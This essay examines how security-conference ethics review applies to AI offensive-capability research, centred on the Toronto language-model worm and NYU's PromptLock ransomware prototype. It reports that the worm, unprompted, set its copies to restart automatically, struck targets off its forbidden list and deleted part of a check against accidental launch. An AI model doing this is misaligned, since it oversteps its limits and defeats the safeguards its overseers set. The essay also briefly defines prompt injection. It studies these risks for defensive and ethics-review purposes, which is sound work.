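# Applying Security Conference Ethics Review to Research on AI Offensive Capability

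## Attack research and its ethics: the background

Computer security research is the study of how attackers break into, disable or misuse computer systems, and how to stop them. Much of it is attack research, in which researchers build an attack, test it and publish the results. The four leading academic venues are the annual conferences USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), ACM CCS and NDSS. These conferences have developed rules on research ethics over more than a decade. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski et al., 2026) traces the first papers on the subject to 2009, when network researchers disagreed over whether it was acceptable to infiltrate botnets (networks of hijacked computers under a criminal's control) to study them. That dispute led to *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally et al., 2012), a statement of ethical principles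 for computing research that security conferences still cite.

Many of these rules were written for the familiar case in which a researcher finds a flaw in a product and somebody else can repair it. Researchers now also use AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks with software tools, to mount whole attacks, and the same rules may not fit that work.

### Why researchers build and publish attacks

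The usual defence of attack research, which can look reckless to an outsider, is that nobody can fix a flaw they don't know about. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and vendors handle flaws, notes that vendors supply the fixes but are not the only ones who can find the flaws. USENIX, the association behind USENIX Security, reminds authors in its 2026 call for papers that an adversary may find the same flaw independently, in which case a researcher who kept quiet has left users exposed.

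Attacks also test claims of safety. In several earlier evaluations, researchers had dismissed small, freely downloadable AI models as too weak to pose much of a threat in hacking or self-replication. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, gave one such model better supporting software and found that it could spread a program across a sealed test network, a result that challenged the earlier assessments.

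However, knowledge of a flaw helps defenders only if they can act on it, and CERT/CC warns that it can increase the attackers' advantage where they cannot. Even releasing a patch does not guarantee protection. A patch for the flaw behind WannaCry, a program that disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, had been available for months before the outbreak.

### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular product or configuration that an attacker can use and someone can usually fix. A network camera that ships with the same password on every unit has one. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* defines the term more widely, as any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, and lists design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems among the causes, as well as programming errors. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability,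 such as a script that logs in to those cameras with the factory password.

Malware is software written to work against the owner of the machine it runs on. It includes ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key, and worms, which copy themselves from one machine to the next. WannaCry was both ransomware and a worm. Worms of that generation carried a fixed set of exploits, so defenders could stop them by patching the flaws those exploits used.

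An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3, is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a request or close an account, but it has no such control over a copy running on someone else's computer. An agent harness is software that gives a language model tools, memory and a sequence of steps. A simple harness passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output so that the model can choose its next command.

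Dual use describes knowledge or tools that help both defenders and attackers. One of USENIX's examples is program analysis that lets either group find vulnerabilities faster.

### Three kinds of finding

Research on AI and attacks produces three kinds of finding, which differ in who, if anyone, can fix the problem.

Sometimes an AI agent finds a flaw in ordinary software, such as a memory error in a web browser's source code. This is a familiar kind of flaw, and the browser's developer can patch it just as if a person had reported it. If the same flaw is in dozens of products, USENIX suggests that researchers go through a coordinating body such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

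In other work a researcher finds a flaw in an AI product. The standard example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and an AI assistant that reads the text obeys them. The researcher can still report the flaw to the company behind the assistant, which can fix it or at least make it harder to exploit by retraining the model, filtering what it reads, or limiting what it may do without asking. Reporting helps less with an open-weight model, because the developer can release a better version but cannot replace the copies people already hold.

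The remaining kind is the offensive capability demonstration, which shows that an AI system can carry out an attack or a major part of one. An early example at USENIX Security was PentestGPT, a study of language models for penetration testing (authorised break-ins that test a system's defences). A more alarming example is the University of Toronto worm of Guan and colleagues, which works out a new attack for each machine it encounters. Patching one flaw closes one path, but the worm can still look for others.

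No one can issue a patch for this finding, because it concerns what a model in a good harness can do. Defences that make such attacks less successful are still worth having. Network owners can patch faster and isolate machines from one another, and security firms can look for the worm's behaviour. Companies that host models can refuse to help attackers, although that doesn't stop an attacker with an open-weight model.

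A single paper can include more than one kind of result. If the agent in a capability demonstration happens to find an unknown flaw in a commercial router, the researchers can report the flaw to the manufacturer as usual, but they still have no one obvious to report the demonstration itself to.

### Harm from the experiment and harm from publication

Attack research can hurt people while it is being done and once others read about it. USENIX requires authors to consider both risks, and to justify separately the decision to do the research and the decision to publish it.

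The best-known case of harm from an experiment is the "hypocrite commits" study. Two researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the developers of Linux, the open-source operating system, small patches that looked like repairs but contained bugs, to see whether reviewers would catch them. The developers accepted none of the buggy patches, according to a statement from the program committee of IEEE S&P (2021), which had accepted the paper. But the researchers had deceived the developers and risked putting bugs into critical software. One of the two, Kangjie Lu, apologised in an open letter to the Linux community (2021) for not finding a way to get permission. Publication was less of a worry, because the paper's reviewers already knew that a malicious contributor could try this, though they credited the researchers with explaining why it might be easier than expected.

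Studying malware in a laboratory raises a similar worry. Dittrich and colleagues note that live malware can escape through several layers of protection and infect other computers, and they want reviewers to weigh that risk against the infections and crashes users already face every day. This comparison makes sense for criminals' malware, which is already circulating, but less sense for a program that exists only because the researchers built it.

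Publication can cause harm even when the experiment was careful, because an attacker can learn the method from the paper. A sealed test network protects people during the experiment, while leaving details out of the paper makes the attack harder to copy. Neither precaution replaces the other, so the Toronto group took both.

*The Menlo Report* treats the benefit of publishing a vulnerability as depending on when it is published, because attackers may exploit the information faster than anyone can repair the flaw. Delaying publication helps with an ordinary flaw because the danger falls as users install the patch. Defences against a demonstrated AI capability may well improve during a delay too, but without a patch to wait for, nobody can say when the delay has been long enough.

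This difficulty is older than AI agents. In *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025) discuss EmNetTest, their group's tool for finding flaws in the networking code of embedded devices, the small computers inside appliances and machinery. They warn that attackers might learn about the new flaws before the affected products are patched, or might use the tool to find flaws in other software. Delaying the paper until patches are out addresses the first danger but not the second, because the tool still works on software that nobody has tested. Security researchers were therefore already publishing results that no vendor could fully fix, and demonstrating an AI system's offensive capability makes the risk that patches can't remove much larger.

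### The Menlo principles

*The Menlo Report* takes three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, the founding American document on research with human subjects, and adds one more. Applied to a paper about an attack, they come to roughly this:

- Respect for persons: researchers try the attack only on their own machines or where the people affected have agreed, and they take account of bystanders whom they never meant to study.
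- Beneficence: they weigh what defenders stand to learn against what attackers stand to gain, and reduce the risks they can.
- Justice: they ask who would bear the cost if others used the attack, for instance small organisations with no security staff, and whether those people would share in the benefits of the research.
- Respect for law and public interest: they check the relevant law beforehand, and are open enough about methods and results for others to hold them to account.

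Openness and beneficence conflict in attack research because the details that let another scientist check a result may also let a criminal repeat it. Dittrich and colleagues want data to be available for legitimate research, subject to controls on access and use, so a researcher can withhold material from the public and still be accountable to qualified peers. They also list malicious actors among the stakeholders, which means researchers should consider how such people would use the results.

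Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, call the document the field's de facto reference, but the US Department of Homeland Security, which funded it, has marked it as archived without offering a replacement. They read all 1,154 papers from the four leading conferences of 2024 and found that only 36 cited it by name, although 251 contained reasoning that matched its principles. Its four principles are not obviously outdated, and none of them depends on there being a flaw that someone can fix.

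### What an institutional review board covers

Whether universities can leave attack research to their existing ethics boards depends partly on what those boards review. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) approves research on human subjects under a federal regulation, the Common Rule. *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Among other things, the board checks that the risks to subjects are small and reasonable, that subjects have consented, and that researchers protect their privacy.

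An attack on a laboratory's own computers normally involves no such individual, so the board has nothing to approve. Even where the board has jurisdiction, under the regulation it should disregard the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The regulation gives an effect on public policy as its example and does not mention criminals. But someone who copies a published attack is applying knowledge gained in the research, so on the natural reading, the resulting harm is outside the board's remit.

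USENIX also does not expect IRBs to know computer security or its norms, so it tells authors that IRB approval cannot replace their own ethical analysis. The Minnesota study is often cited as proof that IRBs lack this expertise, but it is imperfect evidence. The university's IRB ruled that the study was not human-subjects research, and the IEEE S&P program committee later concluded that it had violated the Menlo guidelines. However, IEEE S&P also found that the researchers had given the IRB too little detail about the experiment.

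Few researchers without human subjects report going to an ethics board. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found that 99 of the 116 papers with human subjects mentioned a board's review or approval, compared with 52 of the other 1,038. Many of those 1,038 were proofs or system designs that no board would need to see, so the 986 that mentioned no review are not all failures of oversight. But the difference does show that researchers' decisions to go to a board depend almost entirely on whether they have human subjects.

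In 2012, Dittrich and colleagues proposed that ethics review should depend instead on whether research could harm humans, even if it does not study any. Research on a computer worm in a sealed laboratory would then qualify for review. Conferences have since moved some way towards this by setting up their own research ethics committees to examine submissions that raise ethical concerns.

### Which rules need a fixable flaw?

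Discussions of ethics in technical security papers are mostly about disclosure. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found 257 papers that mentioned reporting vulnerabilities, against 159 that weighed risks and benefits. Under the USENIX disclosure rule, researchers should report a vulnerability as soon as they discover it, unless there are strong reasons for another timetable. The report should usually go to a responsible party, such as the manufacturer, so that work on a repair can begin. This assumes that the flaw can be fixed and that the researcher can find out who should fix it, or at least find a coordinator who knows.

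Other rules depend on fewer assumptions. Researchers can write a stakeholder analysis, an account of who the work may harm and what they did about it, even when there is no vendor to notify. They can also isolate a test network for the same reason as before. Limits on publication are harder to classify. An embargo, the period between private notice and publication, ordinarily lasts until a fix is released or an agreed date arrives. Withholding code for a few months can protect users while a patch is being prepared, but if no patch is possible, the flaw will still be there when the code is released.

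AI conferences therefore need to identify which of the security conferences' rules assume a flaw that can be fixed and a known party who can fix it. Those rules can still govern any individual vulnerability found during a capability demonstration, but for the demonstration itself, AI conferences would need rules that don't depend on this assumption.

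## Two university demonstrations: a worm and a ransomware program

Two university teams have had to decide how to handle a demonstration of offensive capability with no vendor to report it to. The Toronto group planned in some detail how to handle its worm. A team at New York University (NYU) had less control, because in August 2025 a security company found a copy of the team's ransomware program and publicly announced it without knowing who had written it.

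### What the Toronto worm did

Guan and colleagues, from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow, released their paper on 2 June 2026. They wanted to know whether a language model could drive a worm on its own. They used an open-weight model that was released in 2025 and fits on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU). They did not retrain the model and worked only on the harness around it.

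The researchers built a target called FakeCorp, a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines (computers that exist only as software). Most were Linux or Windows servers and workstations, and others imitated devices such as cameras and printers. The researchers planted at least one vulnerability on every machine. Some were catalogued software flaws, including the one that WannaCry used, and others were bad practices, such as a default password or a service that required no login.

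They started the worm from one machine, let it run for seven days without intervening, and did this 15 times. Because the worm could alter its own logs, they also inspected each machine for independent signs of a break-in. These are the averages:

| Stage | Machines | Share of all 33 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm identified the vulnerability | 31.3 | 95% | |
| Worm gained full control | 23.1 | 70% | 74% |
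| Worm launched a working copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% | 88% |

Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network. That figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, so it covers only the machines whose vulnerability the worm had already identified. The share of all 33 machines is 70%. Their replication figure, 61.8%, does use all 33. The mistake is small and the result is striking either way, but people repeat the 73.8% figure. Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, told Fortune readers that the worm had broken into nearly three-quarters of the machines.

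In individual attempts, the worm identified the right vulnerability 82% of the time but gained full control only 44% of the time. Most failures at the takeover stage came from faulty attack code, and relatively few from choosing the wrong attack. Repeated attempts made up for these failures, since each new copy could retry machines that had resisted earlier ones. The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model.

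Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control of them in 41 of 67 attempts. It relied on published information that the harness could look up, rather than discovering the flaws itself. For two of the three machines, a single document with public exploit instructions was enough. The test network had no live internet connection, although Goldman describes the worm as reading advisories online in real time. An attacker could still keep an old model current by feeding it new advisories, which would leave network owners less time to install a patch once a flaw is public.

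### How far the result carries over to real networks

FakeCorp was easier to attack than most companies would be. Every machine had a vulnerability and could reach every other machine, and the researchers installed no antivirus or monitoring software. They acknowledge all of this. Their experiment tested whether the worm could adapt to realistic vulnerabilities, but not how it would perform where vulnerabilities are rare or someone is monitoring the network.

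A less obvious limit is that in the 15 main runs, the worm's model ran on a shared pool of GPUs outside FakeCorp, and infected machines sent their requests there. The researchers used this setup because they had only 30 GPUs for everything. It differs from the one Guan and colleagues describe when they argue that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, in which the worm steals computing power by running its model on the victims' own GPUs.

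Guan and colleagues tested the missing step separately by giving the worm administrator passwords for the five FakeCorp machines meant to have GPUs and checking whether it could set up its own model there. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Ordinary copying, without setting up a model, succeeded in 30 of the same 32. So there is evidence that the worm can spread and that it can install its model on a captured machine, but it was not shown doing both in any of the 15 main runs. They accept that their spreading times may therefore be optimistic.

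Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, told Goldman that a worm of this type has to move very large model files around a network, and that defenders could notice the traffic. The main runs left this step out, so they don't show how much it would hinder the worm. O'Reilly added that companies have monitoring and login barriers that could change the outcome dramatically, and called the research a warning sign rather than a surprise. The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) also reported that security experts were not surprised that AI could tailor attacks, given how well it now writes code.

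Gary McGraw, who runs the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, an AI security non-profit, was more alarmed. He told Goldman that the worm was a bigger development than Mythos, the Anthropic model then available only to companies with critical software, because the Toronto group had needed only a generic open-weight model. The experiment supports McGraw's point about who can now build such a worm, but O'Reilly's question about defended networks is still open.

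### Keeping the worm contained

The group started taking precautions when designing the worm. They gave it no tools for hiding its traffic or erasing traces of its activity, and they skipped improvements that would have made it stealthier without making the demonstration more convincing. They also left out persistence, malware's ability to come back after someone shuts it down.

Leaving a feature out of a conventional program is enough to keep the program from using it, but this may not be enough with an agent. In two runs, the worm set up its copies to restart automatically, although its instructions didn't include this, and the researchers had to remove the setup. An ethics committee therefore can't rely on a list of omitted features to know what an agent will do. It also needs an account of what the agent did when it ran, which Guan and colleagues provide in an appendix.

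To contain the worm, the researchers put barriers in the software that runs the virtual test machines, where the worm had no access. They did not count any safeguard inside those machines as a barrier, because the worm was designed to take control of them. The barriers blocked outgoing traffic, and a store of files downloaded in advance stood in for the internet. A separate check was meant to stop anyone from accidentally starting the worm outside the laboratory, for example on a laptop.

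The rule proved sensible. At times the worm removed a machine it was about to attack from a list of forbidden targets. Several other times it deleted part of the check against accidental launches, after a fault in that check had stopped one of its copies from running. The outer barriers held each time. The group later reviewed them and found one minor gap, too narrow for an ordinary two-way connection, and described how to close it.

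In the worst lapse, the researchers accidentally packaged the test network's administrator passwords with the worm during one run. The worm found them, shared them among its copies and spread rapidly. When the researchers tried to shut everything down by hand, they missed one copy, and it spread through the network again. They excluded this run from their results. The passwords worked only inside FakeCorp, so nobody outside was at risk, as they might have been if the passwords had been for the laboratory's own servers. The incident is a good reason for reviewers to ask how researchers will stop an experiment, as well as how they will isolate it.

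### Consultation, redaction and access

Before releasing the paper, the group sought guidance from several university offices. University officials knew how sensitive the experiments were and could help protect the equipment from intruders. The group also described the threat to several Government of Canada bodies, which Guan and colleagues identify on their website only as national science, security and defence bodies. They say they also asked Canadian authorities how to publish without helping attackers. Defence Research and Development Canada was already a partner in a grant that supported the work.

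According to the paper, these conversations influenced the containment, the review before release, the plans for access and the choice of what to publish. Neither the paper's ethics statement nor the website mentions telling the model's developer, which might have wanted to test its next model for the same ability.

The group then edited the manuscript to remove the model's name, most of the workings of the harness, the tools the harness gave the model, and some experimental details. They kept the results, an outline of the design, the list of planted flaws and a long description of the containment. For each detail, they considered both how much it might help an attacker and how much removing it would hamper other researchers. Omitting the model's name harms the science most, because outsiders need it to check the paper's challenge to earlier evaluations on the same model.

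The group will not release the worm's code publicly. When the paper first came out, the group was still working with the university on a plan for vetted access, which would let qualified researchers apply to use the code for defensive work if they accepted conditions. The group also promised to release the test network openly once the paper is formally published, so that others can test defences on it.

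All this appears in an ethics statement that Guan and colleagues placed before the introduction. They cite the USENIX Security 2026 guidelines as representative of the standards they followed. Their stakeholder analysis covers the research team, the public and the research community. It is strongest on the experiment itself, where the public's safety depends on containment. It has only one sentence on the damage a copied worm might do, and no separate entry for those likely to suffer most from one, such as hospitals or small firms without security staff.

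They justify publishing by arguing that criminals and hostile states are probably working on the same thing, so keeping quiet would itself be unethical. Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the project, argues similarly in the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* that it is imperative to understand the threat before bad actors do. This is a good reason to warn people, but it does little to establish how much technical detail the warning should contain, and the group's own redactions suggest that they recognized this.

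The paper was under peer review when the group released it, and the group's website lists it as a preprint (a paper made public before formal publication) without naming a venue. So it comes without a conference's judgment of how the group handled the work. The specialists Goldman interviewed didn't judge that either. They discussed the threat and how to defend against it.

### The NYU ransomware program

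*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more limited demonstration from NYU's Tandon School of Engineering. Ordinary ransomware arrives with its attack code already written, but the NYU program carries instructions in plain English. Once running on the victim's computer, the program sends these instructions to an open-weight model, which writes the code to search the machine, pick out sensitive files, and steal, encrypt or destroy them. The model then writes a ransom note that refers to what it found, and nobody has to direct the attack after it starts.

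The team tested two of OpenAI's open-weight models, a smaller and a larger one, on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. They prepared ten sets of files for each type of machine, and each set of 200 to 500 files included ten sensitive ones. On average, the smaller model identified 63% of the sensitive files and the larger one 69%.

Press reports overstated how well the ransomware identified sensitive files. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* and the student newspaper Washington Square News (2025) both gave a range of 63% to 96%. In the paper, 96% is how often the larger model's attack worked on files it had already selected. The best average for identifying sensitive files on any type of machine was 83%.

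The program also had faults that would cause problems for a criminal. The larger model often refused to read out the contents of private files. The smaller one refused less often, but its encryption code followed the specified method correctly in only one of the eight cases where it ran. An attacker could work around most of the errors, but in rare cases the errors might make files unrecoverable, and a victim would have no reason to pay for those.

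Raz and colleagues also assumed that the attacker already had the program running on the victim's machine, and they gave it no way to spread to other machines, gain extra privileges or evade security software. Their result covers a major part of an attack but not the break-in, which the Toronto worm had to carry out on each machine.

### How a test file became a security alert

According to Washington Square News, the NYU project ran from late July to the end of August 2025. Raz told CyberScoop (*NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'*) that during final testing the team uploaded the program to VirusTotal, a Google service that scans suspicious files with many antivirus products. iTnews reported that the team did not clearly mark the file as academic work. Security companies search VirusTotal for new threats, and Anton Cherepanov of the Slovak company ESET told an ESET interviewer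 that he reviews new uploads there as part of his daily work. He found the program there, and ESET named it PromptLock.

The published dates of the discovery differ by a day. ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* (2025), a notice from Thailand's national response team, gives 25 August. Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU’s Work* (2025) reports that Cherepanov found the file on the morning of 26 August and that ESET announced it later that day. ESET (2025) issued a press release on 27 August.

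NYU's *Cybersecurity News and Insights* dates the university's announcement of the research to 28 August. This is consistent with NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, which reports that ESET learned of the ransomware's origin two days after going public. On 3 September, ESET added a note to its original report saying that the NYU researchers had been in touch and that their prototype closely resembled PromptLock.

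NYU's accounts say that ESET mistook the prototype for real malware, which is a little unfair. ESET didn't know who had written the program, but it judged the danger fairly accurately. Its press release of 27 August already called PromptLock a proof of concept, and Cherepanov said in the interview that the current version posed no serious threat.

This weakens one lesson the NYU team drew. Raz told iTnews that the confusion showed that such systems are sophisticated enough to deceive security experts. But the experts had recognised an unfinished prototype, and their failure to guess its author is not evidence that it would work in a real attack. Raz's statement to CyberScoop that the file had got past all the major antivirus products is more informative, but Cherepanov pointed out that only the code written by the model changes between runs. The program that requests it stays the same, so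 security products can be updated to recognise it.

The false alarm seems to have done little damage. ThaiCERT relayed the warning on 28 August, so a national response team spent time on a university's test file. The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, notes that the program had caused no actual harm. Raz called the upload a stroke of luck because it got people talking about defences. He also acknowledged that the coverage spread so widely because people thought the program was in the wild. Publicity gained through a false alarm may lead defenders to take the next such alert less seriously.

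The upload also fits poorly with the paper's disclosure statement, in which Raz and colleagues write that they never deployed the program outside controlled test environments and released no usable samples. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* says that the program doesn't work outside the laboratory, so the word "usable" is defensible. But the program had left the laboratory, and ESET's report lists seven samples.

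CyberScoop reported that the team was withholding scripts and requests to the model for fear that attackers would use them. ESET had meanwhile extracted the program's instructions from the samples and published a picture of one, and the NYU paper includes the instructions in an appendix. The team was therefore inconsistent about what to keep from attackers.

Earlier notice would have prevented most of the confusion. If the NYU team had clearly labeled the upload or privately told the main security companies beforehand, ESET could have described PromptLock correctly on the first day, and ThaiCERT would have had no reason to warn about unexplained malware. The team could also have kept to its own timetable, which the discovery forced it to bring forward. Antivirus companies could not have fixed the underlying problem, but if the team had given them the program and its measurements of how the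 program behaves, they could have worked on detecting it before the public heard of it.

Notice would not have taken the capability away from attackers, who could download the same models as the NYU team. Some criminals were already using AI in similar ways. CyberScoop noted that in the same month Anthropic reported a criminal using its Claude model to steal data and extort money from at least 17 organisations. Google's analysts later found malware that uses language models in real attacks, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*.

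## How ethics review works at the main security conferences

At the four leading security conferences, most of the people who judge an attack paper's ethics are volunteers who also judge its scientific quality. They work from the paper, its attachments, and the authors' answers to their questions.

### From submission to decision

Hantke and colleagues reconstructed the usual ethics review procedure from 99 calls for papers, 37 review forms and interviews with 20 researchers. Half of the interviewees were senior, and most of those had chaired a program committee (the reviewers for one year's conference) or a research ethics committee (REC).

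Authors first describe any ethical issues in a section of the paper or a field on the submission form. Reviewers then read the paper, mainly for its technical merit. If a reviewer sees a possible ethical problem, they flag it on the review form, and one or two members of the research ethics committee (REC) read the paper to see how the authors dealt with it. They can ask the authors questions through the submission website. The REC then makes a recommendation to the program chairs, who decide.

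A research ethics committee (REC) can't reject a paper itself. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy tells authors that its REC "may suggest" rejection to the chairs. Chairs have sometimes published a disputed paper with a statement about its ethics on the first page.

Most interviewees saw rejection as a last resort, because authors can often fix a problem during review, for instance by reporting a vulnerability to its vendor. They can't undo the mistreatment of a participant, however. Similarly, if a paper demonstrates an offensive capability, its authors can still cut details from the text or change their plans for the code, but they can't improve the containment of an experiment that is over.

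Whether a conference can insist on such cuts depends on which decisions it can make. USENIX can accept a paper on condition that a "shepherd", a reviewer who oversees the final changes, approves the revised text. The NDSS Symposium has a similar category for minor revisions. IEEE S&P has no conditional acceptance, so reviewers who wanted fewer details in a paper about a worm would have to say so while they were still questioning the authors, or note the concern in the short public review that the conference prints with each accepted paper.

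ACM CCS has no central ethics committee. Its track chairs, who each oversee reviewing in one area of research, handle ethics within their own area. The person judging the ethics therefore knows the technical subject, but the authors' choice of track affects who that person is. USENIX wants a paper that uses AI for a security task filed under that task, and gives PentestGPT, the early study of AI for authorised break-ins, as an example of systems security. The first people to read a capability demonstration there may therefore know a lot about networks but less about AI models.

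The first USENIX REC, in 2022, consisted of 15 experienced program committee members. By 2025 the conference had added philosophers and paired them with technical members. Staff from the research ethics office at CISPA, a German computer security research centre, serve on the USENIX committee.

### How the procedure developed

When the conferences were small, the program committee met in one room and discussed every submission, and members raised ethical concerns during these discussions. USENIX Security added a single sentence about ethics to its call for papers in 2013. NDSS followed in 2015, and IEEE S&P and CCS in 2017. IEEE S&P was the first of the four to name *The Menlo Report* in a call, in 2022, ten years after the report came out.

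IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up the first RECs in the same year, and NDSS now has one called the Ethics Review Board. Nine people interviewed by Hantke and colleagues mentioned the "hypocrite commits" paper as a reason for the growing concern with ethics. One senior interviewee thought it had only been a catalyst and pointed to rising ethical sensitivity across society. The number of submissions also mattered. It has more than doubled since 2020, and a committee that can no longer discuss every paper needs a way to pick out the difficult ones.

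The early ethics arguments were about botnets and leaked personal data, and the later ones were about the Linux developers. In each case the research itself affected people outside the team, whereas the main danger of demonstrating an AI's offensive capability is that somebody copies the demonstration.

### The USENIX stakeholder analysis

The most detailed instructions are those that USENIX issued for its 2026 conference. Every paper had to include an appendix called "Ethical Considerations", and by default this had to contain a stakeholder analysis with four parts:

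- Stakeholders: every person or organisation that the work may affect, including the research team and society at large.
- Impacts: what the experiment may have done to each of them, and what publication may do to them now or in the future. A violation of someone's rights counts even if it causes no tangible loss.
- Mitigations: what the authors did to reduce each harm, and which harms remain.
- Decisions: why the authors went ahead with the research, and why they then decided to publish it.

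A full list of stakeholders for the Toronto worm would include the likely victims, the model's developer, and the security companies that would have to detect a copy. The Toronto group's much shorter analysis may have been enough to justify running the experiment, but it gives little support for publishing it.

Separating the decision to do the research from the decision to publish it is especially useful for work on AI offensive capability. If a team had to give only one justification for the whole project, careful containment could easily make the publication look careful too.

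USENIX also expects authors to ask how someone outside the project would judge the work, rather than choose a decision and then look for an ethical argument that supports it. Authors cannot simply point to an earlier paper that did something similar, because the balance of benefit and harm may have changed since. This rule is sensible for AI, where the same experiment with a newer model may produce a much more capable attacker. For example, USENIX's past acceptance of PentestGPT does not justify publishing every detail of a stronger agent.

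Ethical principles can also conflict. Publishing a warning about a worm may satisfy beneficence by doing more good than harm overall, but raise a problem of justice if most of the harm falls on organisations that can't afford to respond. USENIX doesn't rank the principles, but it asks authors to explain which course they took and why, and to defend any assumptions about how likely the various outcomes were.

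USENIX also requires authors and reviewers to acknowledge that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it. It gives no example of such a case and no test for recognising one, so a reviewer who cites this principle against a paper would have to supply the whole argument.

The appendix's one-page limit also creates a practical difficulty. Authors may add any number of optional appendices at submission, but reviewers don't have to read them. The Toronto group describes its containment at length in an appendix, so under these rules a reviewer could judge the containment from only a paragraph.

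USENIX expects researchers who discover a harm only afterwards to admit it, document it and try to put it right. But it considers it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway, and then advise others on how to avoid it. AI agents make foreseen and unforeseen harms harder to tell apart, since they do things that nobody told them to do. When the Toronto worm set up its copies to restart automatically, the group could fairly call this unexpected, and it harmed nobody outside the laboratory. The next team to build such a worm would find that harder to claim, because the behaviour has now been reported.

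### Experiments on live systems

When researchers test a live system, meaning one that real people are using, without consent, USENIX wants them to work out beforehand how much of the provider's computing resources or staff time the test might use and how it might affect other users. They should look for safer methods, even if these are harder to carry out, and keep the experiment as small as they can. The paper should explain why the method was necessary, which risks remained, and why the researchers could not remove them.

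USENIX counts online access to an otherwise non-public model as a live service. So a team that runs its attack agent on a commercial AI model is experimenting on a live system, even if it owns every machine the agent attacks. The team may also be breaking the AI company's terms of service. If so, USENIX expects the authors to have weighed the risks and concluded that the violation was appropriate, but accepts that they may want to omit some or all of the details from the paper.

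A team that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware has none of these obligations. This is reasonable for the experiment itself, since there is no provider to harm. But as a result, the live-system rules are strictest for research on models whose use a company can monitor and cut off, and hardly apply to research on models that an attacker could run unnoticed.

For 2027, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has its own rule for any experiment that interacts with a live system the authors don't own. Its examples of harm include wasting employees' time and "upsetting or confusing" a system's owners, operators or users. The Linux developers in the Minnesota study experienced both. The rule would arguably also cover the NYU team's upload to VirusTotal, which is a live service. The upload confused at least one security analyst, and under this rule the team would have had to discuss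 in detail what it had done to prevent that.

### Innovations with good and bad uses

A single paragraph in the 2026 USENIX guidelines, on innovations that can have both good and bad outcomes, comes closest to covering capability demonstrations. Besides program analysis, USENIX gives two examples. Anonymity software protects people under repressive governments but also hides criminals, and research on why people fall for phishing (messages that trick them into giving up passwords or money) helps attackers as well as defenders. USENIX says researchers should think broadly about good and bad effects throughout a project, including when they choose it and when they publish.

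For capability demonstrations, this paragraph confirms that possible misuse by others is a proper subject for ethics review, even when the experiment harmed nobody and there is no vulnerability to report. It also moves the question of misuse to the start of the project, when a team can still decide to build something less dangerous, as the Toronto group did when it left out tools for hiding the worm's traffic.

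The instruction to think broadly about dual-use innovations does not specify what authors should do next. The disclosure rule is much more definite, since authors must name whom they told about a vulnerability and risk rejection if they delayed without a convincing reason. For dual-use innovations there is no default, nobody to notify, and no level of risk at which authors should remove details, so a team could think broadly, publish everything, and still comply.

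The examples are also easier cases than a worm. Defenders can run a program analysis tool on their own software, so releasing it helps them directly. They have little reason to run a worm except to test their defences. Most of the benefit of demonstrating a worm comes from knowing that it works, and a paper can convey much of that without explaining how to build one. The guidelines don't distinguish between benefits that depend on releasing the method and those that don't, although arguments about this kind of paper are often about that distinction.

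USENIX kept the paragraph on innovations word for word between its 2025 and 2026 guidelines. In the same revision, it expanded the passages on disclosure, live systems and the wellbeing of research teams with instructions about what authors must state.

### From a mandatory section to an optional one

USENIX Security was the first of the four conferences to require a discussion of ethics in every paper, starting with its 2025 conference. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) listed new ethics guidelines and an extra page for the discussion among the main changes. Authors had to consider ethics thoroughly but did not have to follow the guidelines exactly. Many of them missed the new requirement, and numerous rejections followed.

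The rules for 2026 were stricter. The discussion had to be in a separate appendix with a fixed title, and authors who didn't want to do a stakeholder analysis had to justify using another method. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing, inadequate or incorrectly titled.

The chairs for 2027 then made the appendix "no longer mandatory" in USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), but they still strongly encourage it and refer authors to the 2026 guidelines for help. Reviewers will continue to evaluate the ethics of every submission and can ask authors for more information, and the conference can still reject a paper on ethical grounds.

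The chairs explain briefly that they expect most papers to use established approaches that need little ethical analysis, and that they want authors and reviewers to save their effort for cases with "new and/or substantive risk of harm".

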